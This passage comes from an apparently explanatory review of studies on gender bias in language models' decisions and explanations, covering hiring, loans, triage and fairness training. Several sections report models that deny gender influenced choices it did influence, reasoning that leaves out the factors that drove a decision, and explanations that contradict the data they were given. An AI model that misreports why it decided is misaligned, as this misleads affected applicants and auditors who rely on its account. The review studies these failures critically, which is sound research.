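The paper's formal definition of citing a factor is also a problem, because it includes dismissing the factor as irrelevant. Grok sometimes dismissed applicants' demographics this way, calling them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting" in the loan task. If the decision then depends on gender anyway, the explanation contains a false denial, which is worse than not mentioning gender. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that such disclaimers can trigger the filter by mistake.

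Models sometimes report that gender had no influence on a decision when it did. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) gave models dilemmas in which a woman and a man proposed different decisions, and asked whether gender had influenced their choice. The models frequently changed sides when the two people's genders were swapped, yet labelled gender "No Influence". Among the cases where the choice flipped, every model supported the woman's proposal more often than the man's. Asking a model whether gender affected its decision is therefore not a substitute for swapping the genders and comparing the results.

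In a different setting, *Belief-Sim* (2026) had models predict how different people would respond to misinformation, and some openly justified their predictions with assumptions about gender, age or education. That task is about demographic groups, so there is less reason to avoid mentioning them than in a hiring decision.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to help much. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which shares its base model but wasn't. On loan decisions, each model had three unverbalized biases, and for both, 97% of significant factors were ruled out as unverbalized biases because the reasoning cited them. Only QwQ-32B had an unverbalized gender bias.

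### Larger effects in a more competitive job market

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already found gender and race effects of up to 12 percentage points using résumés from the same collection. Every prompt contained one of four instructions not to discriminate. The models treated the groups almost equally when the prompt was simple, but large gaps appeared when the researchers added a real company's description of its culture or told the model to interview only the top 10% of applicants. The gaps favoured women over men and Black candidates over white candidates, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. The gaps persisted when the researchers deleted all diversity-related language from the company description.

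Karvonen and Marks provide the clearest available result on written reasoning. In one competitive scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet, which Arcuschin and colleagues also tested, selected women and Black candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined the model's reasoning for the 63 résumés on which its decision flipped, and none of it acknowledged gender or race. Chance could explain some of the flips, but the gap is too large for chance to explain them all, so the reasoning must have left out a factor that affected some of the decisions.

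In one published example, the model recommends interviewing Tamika Williams because of her 20 years of experience and transferable skills. It rejects Todd Baker, who has the same résumé, over his government background and the résumé's format. The two names differ in race as well as gender, so the example can't show whether race or gender made the difference.

Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that they found smaller effects than the earlier study because their models reasoned before deciding. This fits part of the earlier study, where reasoning removed the racial gap caused by a company description. But the gap returned when the prompt also required high selectivity, and Claude showed a gap of 10 to 11 points even when it reasoned. The competitive scenario probably explains some of the difference between the two studies.

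Asking older models for reasons didn't consistently reduce the gender gap either. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 and found that asking for reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Most of these models were more willing to hire women but recommended lower pay for them, so a model that favors women in one decision can still disadvantage them in another.

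### Does biased reasoning go with biased answers?

If a model's explanations reflected its biases, biased answers should come with biased explanations. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from BBQ, a dataset designed to reveal reliance on stereotypes. For example, a question may ask which of two people committed a crime when the text gives no clue. Llama 3 70B judged whether each explanation was biased. Across 11 kinds of bias, the correlation between biased explanations and biased answers was always below 0.6. For gender identity, the correlation was statistically significant in four of the five models.

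Rajwal and colleagues conclude that models that make biased decisions don't always give biased explanations. Their figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the study counts every wrong answer as biased. Some wrong answers are simple misreadings, and there is no reason to expect a prejudiced explanation for those.

The correlation between two yes-or-no labels also cannot reach 1 when one label is more common than the other. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are biased but only 10% of its explanations are. Even if every biased explanation accompanied a biased answer, the correlation would be 0.51. A correlation below 0.6 can therefore be close to the highest possible.

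The prompt asked for an answer followed by an explanation, so if the models kept to that order, their explanations were post hoc. In a separate experiment, the researchers put explanations into the prompt before the model answered. A model's own unbiased explanations generally improved its answers and its biased ones made them worse, so reasoning can affect the answer when it comes first.

### Gender inside the model

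If gender changes a decision without appearing in the text, it should still leave a trace in the model's internal numbers. Karvonen and Marks looked for this trace in four open models. They averaged the internal numbers for texts about women and for texts about men, and took the difference as a "gender direction". They then moved every new text to the midpoint along that direction:

$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v,u\rangle - b\bigr)\,u$$

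Here $v$ is the list of internal numbers for one token at one layer, $u$ is the gender direction scaled to length 1, $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along that direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the average positions of women's and men's texts. If men's texts average 2 and women's texts average 6, then $b$ is 4, so a text at 5.5 moves to 4. The parts of $v$ perpendicular to $u$ stay the same.

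With this edit for both gender and race, the gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The directions came from a separate set of artificial examples, so the edit wasn't tailored to the résumés. This is good evidence that the models' decisions depended on an internal signal of group membership. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside auditors of commercial systems rarely have.

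Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, studied where the preference for women comes from. They had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates in 177 occupations. The 20 models trained further to follow instructions and human norms chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, a relative difference that isn't comparable with the percentage points above. Models with only pre-training showed little preference. In ten matched pairs of models with and without the further training, the training made the advantage for women about five times as large.

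Arcuschin and colleagues suspected that training against discrimination had overcorrected, and noted that a proper test would compare models before and after such training. This comparison supports them on when the change happened, but not necessarily on what caused it, because the further training also changes much else. For example, the models became far more responsive to qualifications.

For three of the matched pairs, Wang, Shen and Thaler also examined internal representations. They changed one candidate's stated gender from male to female and measured how far this shifted the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate at each layer. In Olmo-3-32B, an open model from the research institute AI2, the further training barely changed this shift in the early layers but increased it in the deeper ones. The last layer feeds directly into the answer, so a shift there adds little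 to what the answers already show. The models answered only "1" or "2", so the study can't show whether they would have mentioned the preference.

The direction of the bias differs between studies. The *PNAS* study of résumé screening found that women were disadvantaged in occupations where few women work, while all 20 of the instruction-trained models here favoured women overall. Arcuschin and colleagues tested only information technology jobs, so their hiring results can't resolve this disagreement.

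### Newer models

Gender still affects models' decisions, but the size and direction of the effect vary. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 13 models on résumés. Ten favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gap. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured women in the two studies described above, so a model that shows no significant gap on one test may still show one on another.

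*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that all five models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured women when given Japanese résumés. Telling the models to be neutral made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly the whole effect. *When the Top Answer Decides* (October 2026) reported that five of six decision models gave women a significantly higher probability of a favourable answer. Swapping a man for a woman changed between 1% and 3.5% of the decisions.

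These figures describe models' decisions, not whether their reasoning discloses gender's influence. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) comes closer to that question. When GPT-5.5 reasoned before judging a moral dilemma, the share of cases in which its verdict depended on demographic details fell from 20% to 10%. However, those details weren't limited to gender, and more consistent verdicts don't show that the model explained its decisions more candidly.

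In the same study, Anthropic and OpenAI returned only summaries of their models' reasoning, while the full text was available for DeepSeek and Qwen. This makes the tests harder to repeat on the leading commercial models, because if a summary doesn't mention gender, an auditor can't tell whether gender was missing from the reasoning itself or only from the summary.

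## Do models explain the same decision differently for women and men?

Models sometimes explain the same kind of decision differently for women and men, but the differences researchers have traced to gender itself are small. The largest gap comes from a model that makes the same mistake about anyone with a certain amount of work experience, which more of the women than the men have. Other reported differences may be no larger than those caused by any slight change to a prompt.

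To study explanations separately from decisions, researchers fix the decision in advance so that only the explanation can vary. Van den Bulck and colleagues did this with explanation narratives, in which a language model restates SHAP scores in plain language. *Tell me a story! Narrative-driven XAI with Large Language Models* had introduced these narratives because SHAP scores are often too technical for users to understand and act on.

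### Explaining a refusal

In Van den Bulck and colleagues' study, the language models only wrote the explanations. The decisions came from random forests, which are conventional statistical models that combine many decision trees. The team trained one on each of four data tables, which covered German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese secondary-school students and US law students. None of the random forests received gender or any other protected attribute.

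Most of the decisions are hypothetical. For example, the random forest for Saudi employees predicts who will leave their job, and the team imagined an employer that denies promotion to anyone with a high predicted risk of leaving. They also imagined that students who seem likely to fail have to take remedial classes, and that a law school rejects applicants who seem likely to fail the bar exam. The team sampled 100 people with an unfavourable decision from each dataset.

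Five language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 14B) then wrote narratives of up to 250 words for these people. The prompt gave the person's data, comparison figures for people with a favourable decision, and the three facts with the largest SHAP scores. It also stated that the random forest had not used the protected attributes.

The team used another model, Grok 4.20, to extract the claims from each narrative, then compared them with the prompt. They measured how often a narrative stated a fact correctly, gave the right direction (whether the fact counted for or against the person), and put the top three facts in the right order. They also recorded which other facts it mentioned and how positive it sounded. In a manual check of 100 narratives, Grok had extracted everything correctly from 94.

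### Three versions of each prompt

The team wrote three versions of each prompt. One disclosed the person's protected attributes, one withheld them, and one disclosed them with a single attribute swapped, such as "male" instead of "female". Five comparisons between the resulting narratives help locate the cause of a gap. For gender, they are:

| Narratives compared | What a difference suggests |
| --- | --- |
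| Women and men, attributes disclosed | There is a gap, whatever its cause |
| Women and men, attributes withheld | Other facts in the profiles cause a gap |
| The same women (or men), attributes disclosed and withheld | Disclosure changes the narrative |
| The same people, true gender and swapped gender | The gender label changes the narrative |
| Women labelled as men, and actual men | Other facts cause a gap even when the label is the same |

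Suppose a model's explanations for refusing loans are more negative in tone for women than for men. If changing only the gender in the prompt from female to male makes a woman's explanation as positive as a man's, the gender label caused the difference. If her explanation stays as negative, the cause is something else in her profile, such as a low bank balance.

### A mistake that affects more women

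The clearest case is GPT-4o-mini's explanations of decisions about the Saudi employees. In the random forest, one to five years of work experience counted in an employee's favour. In 37 of 39 cases, GPT-4o-mini's explanation instead gave that experience as a reason for the refusal, on the grounds that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". That sounds sensible but contradicts the SHAP scores in the prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such a statement a plausible falsehood. Across the study, 86% of errors about the direction of a fact's effect presented a favourable fact as a reason for the refusal.

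GPT-4o-mini made this mistake about men too, but it affected women more often because 53% of them had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men. It correctly identified whether the most important fact helped or hurt the person in 37% of the women's narratives and 70% of the men's. A woman who believed her narrative might try to make up for a lack of experience when her experience had actually helped her.

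This one mistake could explain roughly 25 points of the 34-point gap. If experience was the most important fact for everyone with one to five years of it, a 95% error rate would spoil about 50% of the women's narratives and 25% of the men's. The rest of the gap could come from other facts or from chance.

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested the cause more fully for age, where the same mistake produced a similar gap. GPT-4o-mini gave the right direction for 34% of young employees, and labelling them as older barely changed this (32%). The model was right much less often for young employees labelled as older than for employees who really were older (31% against 68%). So the mistake depended on work experience rather than the stated age.

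The evidence on gender is less complete. The study lists no significant gender gap in GPT-4o-mini's directions when the prompt withheld gender, or between women labelled as men and actual men. With 53 women and 47 men, it may have been too small to detect such gaps.

The German loans show a similar pattern. GPT-4o-mini named the applicant's checking account as the most important factor regardless of the SHAP scores. The account was the top factor for 57% of the men but 38% of the women, so GPT-4o-mini identified the top factor correctly for 90% of men and 65% of women.

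Errors are sometimes more common for men. Among the Saudi employees, Mistral Large put the top three facts in the right order more often for women labelled as men (96%) than for actual men (83%). The team could not identify the reason.

### Withholding gender can add errors

Removing gender from the prompt can't correct a mistake about work experience. With GPT-4o-mini, it also seems to have introduced new mistakes. For Saudi employees, the share of correct facts in women's narratives fell from 95.6% to 84.2% when the prompt withheld the protected attributes.

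The model sometimes replaced an employee's real data with the most common value among employees who had a favourable decision, then based its argument on that value. For example, it told people who had received job offers from other companies that they "have had limited external offers". It made this kind of substitution in 6 of 38 cases when the attributes were disclosed and in 20 when they were withheld.

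It is unclear why withholding gender made such a difference. That version of the prompt also left out age and health, so any of the three could be responsible. The content of the missing lines may not matter, because a small change to a prompt can alter the output of a model that already makes this mistake. Removing an unrelated line, such as the employee's commuting distance, would be a useful control.

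### A less positive tone for boys

GPT-4.1 had no significant gaps in faithfulness, but its narratives for the Portuguese students were less positive for boys than for girls. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured tone by counting the positive and negative words from a standard list:

$$S = \frac{n_{\text{pos}} - n_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{pos}} + n_{\text{neg}}}$$

The score runs from −1 (only negative words) to 1 (only positive words). It averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys.

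Here the gender label does seem to cause the gap in tone. When the prompt labelled girls as boys, the average tone score of their narratives fell from 0.44 to 0.36, about the same as for actual boys. When the prompt withheld gender, the gap between girls and boys was no longer significant. A boy reading his own narrative would not notice any of this, because the text doesn't mention gender.

The difference is also slight. A score of 0.44 means 72% of the words with a positive or negative tone are positive, and 0.37 means about 69% are. In a narrative with 20 such words, the difference is less than one word. The study didn't test whether readers notice it.

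Ministral 14B had a gap in the other direction for German loans, but facts in the profiles other than gender seem to have caused it. When the prompt described the women as men, their narratives still averaged 0.03, compared with 0.12 for actual men. Women more often had a negative account balance, which Ministral tends to describe harshly, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

Some differences in content are reasonable. The language models tended to mention a law applicant's grades when they were good, and more women had good grades. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned grades for 54% of women but 13% of men labelled as women. Making these rates equal would mean leaving out a real strength or praising a weak record.

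### Better models have fewer gaps in accuracy

The two most expensive models were the most faithful and had no significant faithfulness gaps. The last column counts gaps of every kind, including those for age, race and health. Seven of the 19 gaps involve gender.

| Model | Facts correct | Direction correct | Order correct | Significant faithfulness gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 0 |
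| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 0 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 3 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 11 |

A model that rarely makes mistakes can't differ much between groups in how often it makes them, but it can still differ in what it mentions. Claude accounted for half of the 34 significant gaps in what the narratives mentioned, mostly because it often added a disclaimer that gender and race had played no role. These disclaimers used up some of the 250 words. They were more common for non-white law applicants, so those applicants' narratives covered fewer of their other facts.

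Van den Bulck and colleagues found no significant gaps between groups when they combined the two most faithful models with prompts that withheld the protected attributes. This is the most promising remedy in the study, but the samples were small. With about 50 people in each group, if half of all narratives mention a fact, the rate of mention would have to differ between groups by around 20 percentage points to be significant, before any correction for multiple testing.

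Some of the gaps they found may be due to chance. They corrected for multiple testing only within small batches, such as one model's scores for one attribute in one dataset. The basic comparison between groups involved about 100 batches, so around five could contain a significant result even if no real gaps existed. By my count, nine did. The experience error and GPT-4.1's tone are more credible than most of the other gaps because several pieces of evidence point to the same cause.

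### Counting any difference as a disparity

Veldanda also held the decision constant, but without a statistical model. Each prompt states a decision about a person, such as a rejected job application, and the language model has to justify it. The study has 80 templates covering hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each template produces two prompts that differ only in the person's demographic details, usually the name. Of the 80 templates, 21 compare women with men. The study tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

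Veldanda compared the explanations on eight measures. Seven of them cover length, the number of distinct reasons, tone, hedging, reading level, variety of vocabulary and the share of specialist terms. The eighth is how much an explanation changes when the model has to justify the opposite decision. The hedging score is typical of how simple the measures are:

$$\text{hedging}(e) = \frac{\sum_h w_h \cdot \text{count}(h,e)}{|e|}$$

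Here $|e|$ is the number of words in the explanation $e$, and $w_h$ is the weight of the hedging phrase $h$. "Unclear" has a weight of 3, "might" 2 and "typically" 1, so a 50-word explanation that contains each once scores 6/50, or 0.12.

Veldanda's main result is a significant disparity on all eight measures, with p-values below $10^{-62}$. But the test would give a similar result for almost any explanations that weren't identical. For each pair, Veldanda took the absolute difference between the two scores and tested whether the typical difference was greater than zero. An absolute difference is never negative, and the test excludes pairs with no difference, so every remaining pair counts as evidence of a disparity, even if the explanations for women are longer exactly half the time.

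When all 400 pairs differ, this test gives a p-value of about $10^{-67}$, no matter how small the differences are. Half of the reported p-values are about that size.

The effect sizes have the same problem. Veldanda divided the average absolute difference by the standard deviation of the absolute differences and got values from 0.46 to 0.86, the largest of which count as "large" by convention. If the signed differences were just normally distributed noise around zero, the same calculation would give about 1.3.

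### What a same-gender baseline adds

The missing comparison is between two names of the same gender. Suppose a model explains the same rejection to four people, and the explanations have these lengths:

| Name | Words |
| --- | --- |
| Emily | 120 |
| Sarah | 150 |
| James | 130 |
| Daniel | 160 |

The explanations in the four woman–man pairs differ in length by 10, 40, 20 and 10 words, an average of 20. Emily's and Sarah's explanations differ by 30 words, and so do James's and Daniel's. Changing the gender makes no more difference than changing the name within the same gender, so these numbers are not evidence of a gender effect.

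Sending the same prompt twice isn't an adequate way to measure noise. Veldanda used a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. *Instability Floors* (2026) found that three of the four models it ran locally gave the same answer every time at this setting. Repeating a prompt would therefore show almost no noise, even though changing the name can still change the output for reasons unrelated to gender.

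Young and Matthews (2026) found in *EQUITRIAGE* that changing a patient's name can change a model's decision even when the gender stays the same. They asked models to rate the urgency of emergency patients, so their results concern decisions, not explanations. When they repeated 500 prompts unchanged with Gemini 3 Flash, the rating changed in 0.4% of cases. When they replaced the patient's name with another of the same gender and race, it changed in 18.5%, more than when they changed both name and gender (11.7%).

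Replacing the name with another of the same gender changed 9.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1's ratings, and changing both name and gender changed 12.0%. When the gender changed, the differences in rating showed a bias, with the woman's version getting the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the man's. When only the name changed, the differences were almost evenly balanced, with a ratio of 1.02. An audit that counted only how many ratings changed would find little difference between the two swaps.

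For longer answers, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, turned the same-gender baseline into a statistical test. They collect several answers to a question for each gender, using different names, and split every answer into separate claims. The similarity of two answers is the share of claims that the other answer supports. They then compare the average similarity between genders with the average similarity within a gender:

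$$t = \frac{\bar S_{\text{between}} - \bar S_{\text{within}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2/N_b + \sigma_w^2/N_w}}$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average similarity, $\sigma^2$ is the variance and $N$ is the number of pairs. The label $b$ marks pairs of answers between genders, and $w$ marks pairs within one gender. Ten answers per gender give 100 pairs between genders and 90 within. A clearly negative $t$ means answers differ more when the gender changes than when only the name does. On questions asking for advice or a description of a person, the share of prompts with a significant gender difference ranged from 5% for Claude 3 Sonnet, about what chance would produce, to 32% for Llama 3 8B. These models are old, and the questions didn't ask them to justify decisions.

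An audit of explanations needs at least two names per gender to separate the effect of one unusual name from that of the group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used two per group for this reason. But *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tested AI agents, used five per group, and its design still couldn't separate the two effects. Dozens of names would be better, because with only a few, one that happens to produce long explanations can make its whole group look different.

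### Which gender gets the longer explanation

Veldanda also reports signed differences, which are more informative because they can cancel out. On average, explanations for women were 17.3 words longer than those for men and contained 1.25 more reasons. Both differences were significant. Tone differed by only 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of specialist terms was the same. The reading level of explanations for women was 0.46 of a school grade lower, but this difference wasn't significant.

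The difference in length is weak evidence of a general pattern. Women got the longer explanation in 60% of the 105 pairs, which is barely statistically significant. The pairs also come from only 21 templates, each answered by all five models. Veldanda doesn't mention a correction for testing several measures and groups in this part of the study.

One model may also account for most of the average gender difference. The two explanations in a pair differed by an average of 74 words with Qwen3-32B, but by only 13 with Llama 3.3. Qwen sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. If the other four models showed no gender difference, Qwen would have to write an average of 87 more words for women to produce the overall result.

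Qwen's very short answers may be due to a technical fault. Veldanda limited responses to 512 tokens and removed any reasoning that Qwen wrote before its explanation. If that reasoning counted towards the limit, it could have left little room for the explanation.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, giving five models matched versions of 2,484 résumés and asking for a recommendation of up to three sentences on each. The share of warm adjectives was 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points higher in recommendations for women, and the share of assertive adjectives was 0.3 to 2.1 points higher in those for men. Recommendations for women were also more positive in most cases, but the difference was negligible.

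However, the women's résumés contained words such as "empathetic" and the men's contained words such as "decisive", which Keita and colleagues had inserted to imitate how people often describe women and men. To separate the effect of these words from that of the name, title and pronouns, they took 300 résumés and combined each gender's name, title and pronouns with each set of words. Across four models and two recruiter roles, the name, title and pronouns significantly affected the explanations' use of warm or assertive adjectives in only one of 16 tests, and that effect was the opposite of the stereotype. The differences came mostly from the inserted words, many of which the models repeated.

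The differences can still do harm, because if real applicants describe themselves in gendered terms, models will pass those terms on to the employer. Similar wording also doesn't prove equal treatment. When prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, three of the four models in the same experiment estimated a salary 1.2% to 1.5% higher if the applicant had a male name, title and pronouns.

### Do fairness prompts help?

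Veldanda instructed the two models with the largest differences, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Six of 32 comparisons with the original prompts showed a significant improvement, but neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone, hedging, reading level, vocabulary or specialist terms.

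Four of the six improvements were reductions of 78% to 95% in the difference between groups in how much an explanation changes when the decision is reversed. Veldanda points out that this could mean the explanations became equally specific or equally vague. The other two improvements, both for GPT-OSS-120B, were small reductions in the difference in the number of reasons.

Veldanda suggests that the remaining differences in style come from training and that prompts can't remove them. A simpler possibility is that most of these differences are unrelated to demographics. If changing "Emily" to "Sarah" alters an explanation by 30 words, there is no reason to expect an instruction to treat women and men equally to prevent it. The experiment again used absolute differences, so it can't show whether the prompts failed to remove bias or there was little bias to remove.

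Young and Matthews' triage experiment shows how the choice of measure can change the verdict on a remedy. When they removed the patient's name, age and gender, DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave different ratings to 11.9% of pairs, almost the same as before. But the ratio of 2.15 fell to 1.00, so the changes no longer put women at a disadvantage. (In a follow-up that kept the patient's age in the prompt, the ratio was 1.25.)

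Instructing models to be fair had mixed results. With Gemini 3 Flash, the ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, but the share of ratings that changed stayed at 11.7%. With GPT-4.1 Nano, the same kind of instruction increased that share from 9.9% to 38.1%.

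## Does making a model fairer make its explanations fairer?

Training a model to be fairer doesn't reliably make its explanations fairer. It can leave them unchanged or make them worse. The most detailed attempt to even out explanations between groups seems to have worked to some extent, but it didn't measure whether the model itself became fairer.

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, trained a model on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants and calculated SHAP scores for race. The average absolute score was 0.05, compared with 0.01 after they randomly shuffled race among the defendants. If bias shows up in explanations like this, it is natural to expect that removing the bias would remove the difference.

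Making a model fairer must make the scores of gendered words fairer, because an accurate attribution method will stop highlighting "she" and "he" if the classifier stops responding to them. Wang and colleagues used the same link in reverse by training models with penalties that lowered these scores, which usually made the models fairer too. But explanations may still be more accurate for one gender than the other, because SHAP and LIME rely on incomplete texts, and a classifier that treats women and men alike on complete texts may not do so on incomplete ones. FairBERTa was trained on gender-neutralised text but still had significant gaps in 64% of runs.

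Yang and Howe (2024), in *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, found that training neural networks for fairer outcomes tended to bring the groups' average attribution scores closer together. The theory doesn't guarantee this, and differences could remain even when a model was fair. They compared the groups' scores, but not how accurate those scores were.

### Fairer training on biographies

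In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2024) concluded that fairness and explanation quality are independent. They trained RoBERTa to identify five medical occupations in 10,000 biographies from the *Bias in Bios* collection, where 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. They then tried five training methods meant to increase fairness.

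They measured fairness as the gap between women and men in F1, an accuracy score that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases. They measured plausibility on 100 biographies in which people had marked the words that indicated the occupation. If people had marked six words, for example, the plausibility score was the share of those six that were among the explanation's six highest-scoring words.

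| Training method | Gender gap in F1 (points) | Marked words found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 2.0 | 52.0% |
| Repeat rare cases, such as male nurses | 3.7 | 47.8% |
| Neutralise names, pronouns and titles | 4.2 | 48.7% |
| Give more weight to groups with more errors | 2.2 | 48.8% |
| Penalise overconfidence (spectral decoupling) | 1.0 | 49.4% |
| Penalise predictably easy successes | 1.9 | 45.5% |

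Spectral decoupling halved the measured gender gap, but the model's explanations matched people's markings less well. Both changes are small. With about 1,000 test biographies, the gender gap has a margin of error of roughly four points, so the method may not have changed fairness.

Brandl and colleagues also found almost no change in faithfulness, but their test provides little evidence about it. To compare all the models on equal terms, they checked whether a separate, larger RoBERTa could identify the occupation from the highlighted words. This shows whether the words are informative, not whether the original model relied on them. They also averaged explanation quality over everyone, so their results don't show whether it became more equal between women and men.

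In an experiment with deliberately biased training data, the explanations revealed a bias that the overall gender gap did not show. Every nurse and psychologist in the data was a woman, and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man. Spectral decoupling reduced the gap from 11.3 points to 1.8, but the model still failed to identify a single male nurse, and gendered words had high positive or negative scores in its highlights.

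Neutralising names, pronouns and titles worked much better on these data, leaving a gap of 0.4 points. On the ordinary data, it doubled the gap, even though it made gender much harder to recover from the model's internal numbers (a classifier guessed it correctly 65% of the time, down from 93%). Hiding gender from a model therefore doesn't necessarily make it equally accurate for women and men.

### Evening out explanations of hate speech

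Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, measured the gap between groups directly and tried to reduce it. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as normal, offensive or hate speech, named the group it targeted, and marked the words that justified their label. The study covers eight target groups: African, Arab, Caucasian, Homosexual, Islam, Jewish, Refugee and Women. Men are not included as a group, so the results can show how plausible explanations are for posts about women compared with the other seven groups, but not compared with posts about men.

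Plausibility here depends on how highly an explanation ranks the marked words. Suppose that annotators marked two of a post's five words, and the explanation ranks these two first and fourth. At the first marked word, one out of one word so far is marked. At the second, two out of four are. The average of 1 and 0.5 is 0.75, which is approximately the post's score. (The exact measure is the area under the precision-recall curve.)

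The plausibility gap is the difference between the best-served and worst-served groups:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{g,g'} \left|\mu_g - \mu_{g'}\right|$$

where $\mu_g$ is the average plausibility for posts that target group $g$.

The improved model is a version of RoBERTa whose training minimises a total with three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + a\,L_{\text{words}} - b\,L_{\text{group}}$$

$L_{\text{labels}}$ measures errors in labelling posts, and $L_{\text{words}}$ measures errors in predicting which words the annotators marked. $L_{\text{group}}$ is the error of an adversary, a small classifier trained to guess the target group from the model's internal numbers. Because of the minus sign, the model is trained to increase this error while the adversary is trained to reduce it. Talukdar and colleagues set the weights at 0.2 for the markings ($a$) and 0.5 for the adversary ($b$). They couldn't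 include the plausibility gap itself because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Instead, they hoped that hiding the target group would reduce the gap indirectly.

| Model | Gap, integrated gradients | Gap, SHAP | Women, integrated gradients | Women, SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Improved RoBERTa | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

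The gap narrowed because explanations improved more for the other groups than for posts about women, which already had the best or nearly the best explanations. With integrated gradients, the score for posts about women rose by 0.05, while the score for posts about refugees rose by 0.13, from 0.47 to 0.60.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. With BERT and integrated gradients, the averages for women (0.58) and refugees (0.47) differ by 0.11, not the reported 0.08. The gap calculated from the group averages falls to 0.05 with ordinary RoBERTa and 0.03 with the improved version. By this calculation, three quarters of the reduction came from replacing BERT with RoBERTa, before any fairness training.

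The loss in accuracy is also unclear. Raising the adversary's weight from 0.1 to 1.0 halved the gap, from 0.048 to 0.024, but the F1 scores for the same settings differ between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, F1 is highest at a weight of 0.5 and only 0.6 points lower at 1.0. In the appendix, it falls from 75.4 without the adversary to 73.3 at a weight of 1.0.

### How far to trust the smaller gap

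The improved model learned from the same kind of human markings that Talukdar and colleagues used to score its explanations. Higher plausibility is therefore what the training should produce, and doesn't show that the explanations became more faithful. But the markings can't account for most of the reduction in the gap, as a test of the separate parts shows (the figures are for integrated gradients):

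| Added to ordinary RoBERTa training | Average plausibility | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.55 | 0.058 |
| Human markings | 0.58 | 0.052 |
| Adversary | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| Both | 0.59 | 0.030 |

The adversary alone produced most of the reduction without using the markings.

Another possible problem is overlap between the training and test data. Each post became several rows, one for each combination of annotator and target group. If Talukdar and colleagues divided the rows at random, copies of the same post could have ended up in both sets. They list 15,383 training posts and 1,924 test posts, which suggests that they divided the posts before creating the rows, but they don't state the order.

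The gaps between groups seem to have been calculated partly on training posts. The paper scored 26,721 rows with integrated gradients, and at about two and a half rows per post, the test posts could account for only a fraction of them. The improved model's average plausibility was nearly the same on training rows (0.61) and test rows (0.59), so memorised markings probably had little effect on the average. The paper doesn't give the gap between groups for test posts alone.

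The SHAP results are weak evidence because they come from only 1,400 rows. None of the three SHAP gaps is statistically significant, including the original gap for BERT (p = 0.10). I estimate from the spread of scores implied by the paper's effect sizes that a sample this small would show a gap of about 0.06 by chance, even if explanations were equally plausible for all eight groups. The integrated gradients results are stronger, but Talukdar and colleagues trained each model only once, and retraining alone could reverse a gender gap on GECO.

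The markings are an imperfect standard. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports that HateXplain's annotators agreed only moderately on which words to mark (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Plausibility scores also depend on the share of words marked, because a random ranking scores roughly that share. If annotators mark a third of the words in posts about women but a fifth in posts about refugees, even random highlights will score as more plausible in the posts about women.

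Most importantly, Talukdar and colleagues don't report whether the improved model's predictions became fairer. They conclude that fairer predictions don't guarantee fairer explanations, but their experiment can't show this without a measure of how fair the predictions were. The adversary made the model hide the target group, but Brandl and colleagues' results show that this doesn't necessarily equalise accuracy.

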